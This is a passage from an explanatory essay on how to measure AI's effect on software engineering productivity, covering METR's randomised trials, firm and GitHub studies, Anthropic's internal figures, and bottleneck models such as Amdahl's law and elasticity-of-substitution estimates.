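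The people who remain may not check very thoroughly. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Few organisations could tell whether this matters, because only 22% tracked the defects that reached customers. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that human reviewers can't keep up.

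Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff have instead built tools to monitor the agents. According to the Korean summary, the share of such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. This work takes up some of the time that agents save.

Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its codebase before anyone can merge it. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. Those bugs had all got past the checks Anthropic used at the time, so the result is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer. The case for dropping human review is weaker, because the test didn't measure how often Claude would miss bugs that human reviewers catch.

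In SWE-chat, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines in sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The developers who relied on agents may have been working on riskier code, or on projects where security mattered less, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents caused the difference. At Anthropic, by contrast, engineers deleted or reverted agent-written and human-written code at similar rates, according to the Korean summary.

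### Engineers choose what to hand over

These success rates describe work that somebody decided to give to AI. In the 2025 staff study, engineers said they tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring, and to keep work that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. If their judgements are sound, Claude would do worse on the tasks they kept.

Suppose a team has 100 tasks, 40 easy for AI and 60 hard. When the team gets a better model, its engineers start handing over more of the hard ones.

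| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success rate on hard tasks | 30% | 60% |
| Easy tasks handed over | 35 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard tasks handed over | 5 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Success rate on tasks handed over | 82.5% | 76% |
| Success rate if AI tried all 100 tasks | 54% | 74% |

With the old model, the team sees a success rate of 82.5%, but the AI would succeed on only 35% of the 60 tasks the engineers kept. The new model is better at both kinds of task, yet the logged success rate falls because people trust it with harder work. A team that watched only that rate would conclude that the new model was worse.

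Sorting sessions by difficulty, as Anthropic does, removes only some of this distortion, because engineers still choose which open-ended problems to give Claude. Some of the rise to 76% may have come from engineers learning which problems suit Claude. Alternatively, the open-ended problems may have become harder over those six months, in which case the rise understates Claude's improvement.

Engineers keep some tasks for reasons other than difficulty. Some told Anthropic that they didn't use Claude for jobs that would take less than ten minutes, or that they knew their codebase so well that explaining a problem would take longer than fixing it. Others kept the tasks they enjoyed. An agent might do many of these tasks well, so the share of work people hand over can also understate what AI could do.

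People's beliefs about AI may also affect the data. Anthropic's June survey found that users who automated more of their sessions also thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this from handing over whole tasks, or they may have handed them over because they already believed it, and a record of use can't show which came first.

A team could learn more by giving an agent a random sample of the tickets its engineers kept for themselves. Engineers would review the results without merging anything unsafe, and the team would record how many were good enough and how long the review took. One engineer in the staff study already did something similar by letting Claude try practically every coding problem first. If a whole team did the same for a month and logged the failures, its success rate would include the work engineers normally keep.

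## Measuring speed and output

An engineer who gives an agent a bug and then spends three hours correcting its fix might have finished sooner alone. The share of code written by AI can't show this, and records of what engineers hand over to AI show only part of it. Some researchers therefore measure how much more people get done with AI than without it, rather than who did the work. They don't have to decide whether reviewed work counts as automated, because they count time spent reviewing like any other working time. But they need a fair comparison with work done without AI, which has become hard to find.

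Some researchers report the change in how long a piece of work takes, and others report the speed-up, which is how many times faster people finish it. If AI cuts the time by a fraction *x*, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *x*). An 18% cut in time is a speed-up of 1.22, and a speed-up of four requires a 75% cut.

### METR's first trial

METR ran its first randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the developers' previous experience with such tools varied. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI mainly where they expected it to help, and the tasks done with AI would have differed from the rest from the start.

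Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster. Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers too.

The 19% slowdown is now a historical figure. It describes early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their own projects very well, and METR warned even then against applying it to all software engineering or to future models. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because many current estimates still rely on self-reports.

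### The tasks missing from the follow-up

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. In this trial, 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI for, but it paid them $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150.

In METR's (2026) raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but posts online still presented the 18% as proof of a productivity boost. Bowley (2026) corrects this misreading in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

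Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data an unreliable signal and think developers probably gained more from AI than they did in early 2025. The data is unreliable partly because participants had to agree to do about half their tasks without AI. A growing share of developers refused, and the lower pay made refusing easier. Developers who expected the most from AI had the most reason to refuse, so the trial probably lost the people who gained the most from it.

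The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they left some out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

A few such tasks can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two large ones that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Across all ten tasks, the total falls from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%.

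METR also lost data after it had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers mostly gave up on the slow tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again hide a speed-up.

The recorded times were also doubtful. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. If an agent runs for 60 minutes but needs only 15 minutes of the developer's attention, on a task that takes 45 minutes by hand, AI has made the task take a third longer but cut the developer's own working time by two-thirds. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between tasks with and without AI, so the finished work wasn't always comparable.

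METR judged the missing people and tasks to be the most serious problems, and it considers its estimates a likely lower bound for these developers. It is much harder to say how far the estimates fall below the true speed-up. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a speed-up of about 20%.

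TFD deliberately leaned towards high values, but 20% could still be too low. If the withheld tasks really included 20-hour jobs that AI does in two, the submitted tasks don't represent them well. But both figures are a developer's own guesses, and the first trial gave good reason to distrust such guesses.

### METR's fixed task

METR's plans for a better design included giving everyone the same task and randomising people instead of tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), a METR note, reports a pilot that did both. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing AI model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

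Developers in the pilot didn't have to give up AI, so they no longer had their main reason for refusing to take part. Counting only active human time also avoids the problem of agents running in the background. But 1.8 is the speedup from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, so the gain over working without AI remains unknown. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they are by hand, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast.

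The task also suits AI especially well. In a similar Anthropic test, Claude works alone to make some training code run faster. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. An engineer who spends the day finding out what customers want is unlikely to benefit as much from a new model as METR's participants did.

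### More code at 718 firms, but little more finished work

A trial of single tasks can't show whether a company finishes more software. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data included about 300 million records of work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, such as code changes, tickets and calendar events.

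The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't. If pull requests rise by 25% at the first group and by 10% at the second, they would attribute roughly 15 percentage points to AI. This works only if pull requests would have changed similarly in both groups without the tools. A firm that bought AI tools because it was about to expand would break that assumption. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long firms spent on steps such as legal approval and pilot projects, which plausibly had little to do with growth.

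The older autocomplete and chat assistants had small effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved tickets, which close once the code is in use, and completed "epics", the larger projects or features that tickets belong to. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from no change. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Teams might have started writing bigger tickets, which would hide a real gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

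Much of the missing output was waiting for review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Suppose a team can review 50 pull requests a week, and agents raise the number it opens from 50 to 61. If each review takes 10% longer, the team can review only about 45. It then finishes less work than before despite writing more code, until it finds more time for review or the quality of the code improves.

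Total employment also didn't measurably change after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so substantial job losses among engineers are still possible.

These results don't prove that agents left output unchanged. A 12% rise in finished tickets would be valuable to most companies, and would mean that finished tickets had risen about half as much as pull requests. Ticket counts also miss work that nobody writes a ticket for, such as the small internal tools engineers now build with AI. And the study measures the effect of a firm adopting the tools, so it averages enthusiastic users with colleagues who hardly used them.

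### From lines of code to releases

Individual adopters on GitHub show much larger increases in code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work under a developer's supervision, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request.

They compared each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it without leaving a trace. The earlier developer had to have been active on the matching date, so that a busy adopter wasn't compared with someone on holiday. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

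| What the study counts | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

A release is a packaged version of a program that the developer publishes for others to use. Interactive agents raised lines of code more than eightfold but releases by only 20%. The often-quoted 30% rise in releases includes the effect of autocomplete and corresponds to a seventeenfold rise in lines of code. Autonomous agents add nothing to the 30% because they can't publish releases themselves.

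Some of the rise in activity could come from the timing of adoption, because people often try a new tool when they are about to start a big project. To check, the researchers ran the same comparison on two coding tools that don't use AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, though some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker. Even if timing explained all of the 23%, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain.

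The percentages also average each developer's own percentage change, so they don't measure growth in the total amount of code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters here because, with interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. Averaging this way probably explains part of the gap between this study's percentages and the 30% rise in lines that Chen and Stratton found across whole firms.

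The figure for releases is based on fewer people, because Demirer and colleagues had to leave out everyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. The figure also varied by tool, with releases rising by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled developers.

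Counting releases avoids giving credit for wordy code or for work that never leaves a developer's computer. But a release can contain one small fix or a year of work, so the 20% is too low if releases have become larger. The measure also suits open-source packages better than a service like the online shop, which may put changes live many times a day without publishing a numbered version.

App store data can show whether newly published programs attract users. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But the apps released each month together attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier, smaller monthly groups had. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose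 from 79% to 86%.

Many of the added apps may be poor. But people have limited time to find and try new apps, so a good one could also go unnoticed among 100,000 others. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Ratings and downloads also don't cover software that companies build for their own use, where AI may save the most money.

### Eight times the lines at Anthropic

Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per engineer is similar to the figure for interactive agents on GitHub. The company's page gives two baselines for it. The introduction compares current output per quarter with 2021–2025, while the main text compares output per day in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024.

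The two comparisons can't both be exactly eightfold, because lines per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. If the 2025 average was twice the 2024 level, the five-year average was 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The 2024 baseline is better because it comes before the climb and the company's later figures also refer to it.

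Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one common reason to pad code.

The later figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is more than 45 times the 2024 average, which makes it even harder to treat lines of code as a measure of output. If lines measured productivity, Anthropic's engineers would have become more than five times as productive in a single quarter.

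Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, argues that lines of code can sometimes indicate productivity with coding agents, because there used to be a hard limit on how much an engineer could produce. A team that merges far more code than people could have typed is clearly working in a new way, and daily counts help show when the change began.

### Asking people how much more they get done

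In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, asking them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce on the same kinds of projects without AI models. The median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The comparison was also largely hypothetical, because someone who has used agents every day for a year has to guess how fast they would now work without them.

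An earlier report from the company gave a median answer of two times and an average of more than three for heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, according to a post by wunan on the forum LessWrong. The average was so much higher because some people gave very high answers. The post quotes Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the numbers were inflated. The rise from two to four may reflect real progress if people exaggerated equally both times, but the two groups of respondents weren't the same.

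People can also answer accurately and mean different things. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable). An engineer who uses AI to build ten dashboards in a day, each of which would have taken a day by hand, could truthfully report a tenfold speed-up. But if only one dashboard was worth having, the day produced no more value than a day without AI.

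Survey answers can shift sharply for reasons that have little to do with the tools. In a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Agents improved greatly over that year, so the real savings probably didn't fall that much. Developers may have stopped noticing savings they had got used to, or the survey may have reached different people.

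In the same survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, so when a developer saves an hour, someone else may have to do extra work that the developer's own answers don't capture. Only 28% of respondents noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI.

Researchers would like to rely less on survey answers. METR investigated whether logs could replace them, using 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code. It treated the result as an upper bound on the gain from AI. Estimating how long each task would have taken by hand tends to overstate the gain, because people wouldn't have done all those tasks without AI. Surveys are also still useful for measuring thinking, meetings and other work that coding tools don't record.

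### How fast Anthropic's models improve

For a company that builds AI, improvement in its models is a more direct measure of output than lines of code or staff opinions. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. It looked at computing power, staffing, employee surveys and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

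METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If that means 80% of the added speed, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was before.

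That is well below the fourfold gain that staff reported in March, but both figures can be right. Researchers may do their own tasks four times as fast while the models improve more slowly, because experiments still take time to run. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

Outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

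## Turning a share of tasks into an effect on output

If a team keeps building the same software and the share of work automated is measured against its old working time, each percentage point saves one hour in every hundred, whether the share rises from 10% to 11% or from 98% to 99%. But the points differ greatly in how much more they let the team produce. The percent-complete framing counts each point equally as progress towards full automation, so a company that has automated 90% of its programming sounds nearly finished. That framing is correct for hours saved, but people who quote the percentage usually want to know the effect on output.

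### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole computer program when only part of it runs faster. It works for people too.

Suppose a piece of work takes an engineer one unit of time, and a share *b* of that time is coding. Everything else takes 1 − *b*. If AI makes coding *g* times faster, the coding takes *b*/*g*, so the whole piece of work takes (1 − *b*) + *b*/*g*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

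speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *b*) + *b*/*g*)

In the Microsoft survey by Meyer and colleagues, coding, debugging and testing took up 39% of the day, so *b* is roughly 0.4. If agents made all of that work ten times faster, the total speed-up would be 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56. If they made it infinitely fast, the speed-up would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67, because the other 60% of the day would take as long as before.

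The table starts with 100 hours of work and shows how the effect on output changes as AI takes over a larger share. One column assumes that automated work takes no human time, and the last assumes that checking it takes a tenth of the time the work used to take.

| Share of work time automated | Hours left with no checking | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
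| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | 10 |

Without checking, raising the automated share from 50% to 90% multiplies output by five, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten. Amodei's farming comparison uses the same arithmetic. With checking, going from 90% to 99% raises output by only about three quarters, and the team can never exceed ten times its old speed. A small amount of review therefore has little effect on output at 50% but is the main limit at 99%.

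Anthropic has run into this limit. It cites Amdahl's law in describing its own engineering, and reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. Outside engineering, employees working with AI have also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The speed-up rises steeply as the automated share nears 100%, which also magnifies errors in measuring the share. If a team knows its share to within three percentage points, a measured share of 50% implies a speed-up of 1.9 to 2.1 times, while 95% implies 12.5 to 50 times.

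### When cheap code replaces other work

Amdahl's law assumes that each new feature needs the same amount of code and the same amount of other work, however quickly code can be written. But teams can change this mix to some extent. The managers of the online shop might spend a week arguing over whether customers would rather pick a delivery day from a calendar or a list. If code is quick to write, an engineer can instead build both in an afternoon and let customers try them, which takes more code but fewer meetings.

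Economists describe this kind of choice with the elasticity of substitution, *s*, a number saying how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At *s* = 0 it doesn't help at all, just as extra left shoes are no use without right ones. The formula for the total gain, *U*, is then

*U* = [*b* · *g*^(*s*−1) + (1 − *b*)]^(1/(*s*−1))

if people divide their time in the way that gets the most done. Setting *s* to 0 makes both exponents −1, so the formula becomes 1/(*b*/*g* + (1 − *b*)), which is Amdahl's law. At *s* = 1 the last exponent would require dividing by zero, but as *s* gets close to 1 the result gets close to *g*^*b*. Economists call that case Cobb-Douglas.

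With *b* = 0.4 as before, the gain depends heavily on *s*.

| *s* | Gain if coding is 10 times faster | Gain if coding is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.51 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.60 | no limit |

Two teams could therefore automate the same share of their work with the same tools, and one could gain three times as much as the other. When *s* is below 1, the gain always has a limit. When *s* is above 1, a team that codes fast enough could in principle overcome any bottleneck by writing more code, which is hard to believe if the team is waiting for a customer to make a decision.

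### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's paper on time horizons, used this formula to interpret Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person, which the company thinks overstates the productivity gain. He wanted to know how much faster a researcher would have to do everything, including thinking and writing, to get the same benefit.

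He assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumed that AI gave no help with the other half, and that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one. At *s* = 1, people still spend half their time on coding, so eight times as much code means coding is eight times faster. The overall gain is a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

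For other values of *s*, people change how much time they spend on coding, so the rise in code output, *M*, is no longer the same as the rise in coding speed, *g*. Kwa shows that the two are related by

*M* = *g*^*s* / *U*^(*s*−1)

With *M* fixed at 8, this equation and the one for *U* can be solved together.

| *s* | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time spent coding with AI | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
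| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The total gain hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have all the code they can use and shift their time to other tasks. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code.

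It is also partly luck. Near *s* = 1, Kwa finds that a one-unit change in *s* changes the natural logarithm of *U* by about

*b*(1 − *b*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*]

which is zero when ln *M* is 2, or when *M* is about 7.4. Eight happens to be close to that. Anthropic's later figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average is not. With *M* = 45, the same equations give a gain of 3.7 at *s* = 0.5, 6.7 at *s* = 1 and 12.2 at *s* = 2. The lowest of those would need coding to be about 550 times faster, and the highest would have researchers spending 96% of their time on it. So a method that gave a stable answer for the second quarter of 2026 gives almost none for the third.

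The estimate also depends a good deal on *b*, which Kwa set at 0.5 for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. At *s* = 1 the gain is 8^*b*, which is exactly 2 when coding takes a third of the time. Microsoft's developers spent 39% of their time on coding, debugging and testing, which would give a gain of 2.25, but only 17% on writing new code, which would give 1.4. Researchers at an AI company may well divide their time differently, but anyone who uses Kwa's result still has to decide what counts as coding.

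The strictest version of Amdahl's law assumes that every piece of research needs a fixed proportion of code to other work. Under that assumption, if coding used to take half the time, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of useful code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code as before, which rules out this version if the new code is as useful as the old. Either they found ways to use code in place of other work, or a lot of the added code contributes little to research.

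### How the estimate could fall below two

Kwa considers both possibilities, starting with a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code, such as a page for viewing results, much more than high-stakes code. If low-stakes code took up half of coding time before AI, an eightfold rise implies that AI made it 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster. The total gain is then 2.49. Over the range of shares Kwa finds plausible, the gain is between 2.33 and 2.66.

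The gain would be smaller still if AI makes code wordier. In METR's first trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Using that value reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the gain to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code when this increase began, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But he concedes that code could become bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

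Some code is compact but barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to write code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as code to diagram how every task in a project depends on the others, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for one check. Kwa thinks the gain would fall below two only if AI made people more than 20 times faster at producing such code and the code were worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also write more code than is sensible because writing it with AI is fun.

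Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times. He presents it as his opinion, and others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepts that a twofold gain is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is around 2.5 times. The square root of that is 1.6.

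Rush's assumptions are no less plausible than Kwa's, and public data can't show whose are better. Anthropic could learn much more by randomly sampling merged code and asking engineers which parts would have been worth a day of their own time.

### Weak links and O-rings

Growth economists apply the same formula to whole economies. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output as depending on many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below one. It calls the tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output. In a simple version with two tasks and *s* = 0.5, a firm that produces 100 units of each task has an output of 50. If a machine then supplies an infinite amount of one task, output rises only to 100.

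Jones and Tonetti used this model to estimate how much automation contributed to productivity growth in American businesses. If no more tasks had switched from people to machines after 1950, but the machines already in use had kept improving at their actual pace, about 87% of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The weak links soon limited the gains from better machines for the same tasks, so most of the benefit came from using machines for more kinds of work. The result calls for some caution because the paper is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks were automated each year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

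Their simulations of the future are more speculative. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are automated. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

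Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that the remaining weak links will be automated much sooner. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The share of tasks automated can't settle this, because the effect of 95% automation on output depends on whether the last 5% takes two more years to automate or forty.

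The O-ring model takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one badly done task ruins the rest. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can give more time to the others.

Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours on a feature, with 10 hours each on specifying, coding and reviewing it, and that the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it. AI then does the coding as well as the engineer did. With 15 hours instead of 10 for each of the other two tasks, their quality rises by half, and the feature is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as good. Amdahl's law would put the gain at 1.5. (Doubling the hours rarely doubles the quality, so a real gain would be smaller.)

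If the AI's code is only 40% as good as the engineer's, the result is 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9, and the team is better off coding by hand. At 50% it is 1.13, and the team should switch to AI. A small improvement in the model changes the decision, which is why Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to automate in jumps even when AI improves smoothly.

Exposure scores add up the tasks AI can do as if each were separate. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks depend on one another, this total overstates how many workers AI will displace, and that workers' income can even rise because the tasks left to them become more valuable. Their argument is theoretical and uses no data on programmers, but it fits the pile-up of work at the review stage that Chen and Stratton found.

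How much automating a task raises output can depend on the task's place in the sequence of work as well as its difficulty. In Demirer and colleagues' model, automating one more step helps most when it joins two runs of AI steps, because a person then checks one run instead of two. Productivity therefore doesn't rise in proportion to AI quality.

### The 70% problem

Engineers make a similar bottleneck argument. In *The 70% Problem*, Osmani says AI can turn a clear description into a working first draft within seconds, which leaves the programmer feeling 70% done. The other 30% includes fixing problems such as a missing value that crashes a function, a fault that only appears under heavy load, or a security hole in code that looks fine. Osmani thinks this part takes longer than the first 70% and needs judgement AI can't reliably provide.

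The time the draft saves depends on whether the 70% measures hours of work or how finished the draft looks. Suppose a feature takes 40 hours by hand. If the draft replaces 70% of those hours, the engineer has 12 left and finishes 3.3 times as fast. If the draft looks 70% complete but would have taken only 12 hours to write by hand, the engineer has 28 left and finishes 1.4 times as fast. Software managers had this problem long before AI, with projects described as "90% complete" about halfway through their schedule.

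Osmani's numbers are illustrations of an experience, not measurements, and which parts of the work are easy or hard keeps changing. Agents now fix many of the faults he lists, although the frequent corrections in SWE-chat suggest that finishing the work still takes a lot of human attention.

### What the bottleneck argument leaves out

The calculations with Amdahl's law treat everything except coding as fixed. This may be their weakest point, because AI is also getting better at the remaining work, and a modest improvement there increases the overall speed-up more than any further improvement in coding. In the example with *b* = 0.4, tenfold faster coding gave a speed-up of 1.56. If AI also made the other 60% of the work twice as fast, the speed-up would be 1/(0.3 + 0.04), or 2.9, well above what infinitely fast coding could achieve alone. Kwa's estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI makes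 researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything besides coding.

Anthropic has some evidence on this from its own research. It found 129 moments in coding sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher chose the better next step. By that judgment, the best model of November 2025 chose the better step 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

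Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice was poor. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The results therefore don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that AI's judgement, which tends to be left to people in the bottleneck argument, is improving along with its other abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep some of this work for reasons largely unrelated to AI's abilities.

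Another reply is that people move to whatever is holding up the team when AI takes over their coding. They do, but Amdahl's law already allows for this. In the example, coding falls from 40% of the engineer's week to about 6%, and the 1.56 depends on the engineer using all of the freed time well. The move adds to that gain only if extra time improves the quality of the remaining work, as in the O-ring model, or if the firm can turn people who used to write code into good reviewers. Freed time doesn't help much when the team is waiting for an experiment to finish.

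In a stronger version of the argument, Anthropic says that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people who spend most of their time choosing them can direct far more work than before. Whether this speeds up research depends on how much of the added work is worth doing, which Kwa and Rush disagree about.

Redwood Research's case for tracking the AI-written share still holds, and the finding about 1950 also supports it. If most of the gain from automation comes from machines taking on new kinds of tasks, the share of tasks they do is a sensible measure to follow over decades, even though a one-point rise doesn't always have the same effect on output.

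A team can avoid most of the confusion by converting the percentage into human hours per finished feature, including review. Cutting those hours from 10 to 5 doubles what its people can produce, and so does cutting them from 2 to 1. If the feature originally took 100 hours, the same changes would raise the percentage from 90% to 95% and from 98% to 99%.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

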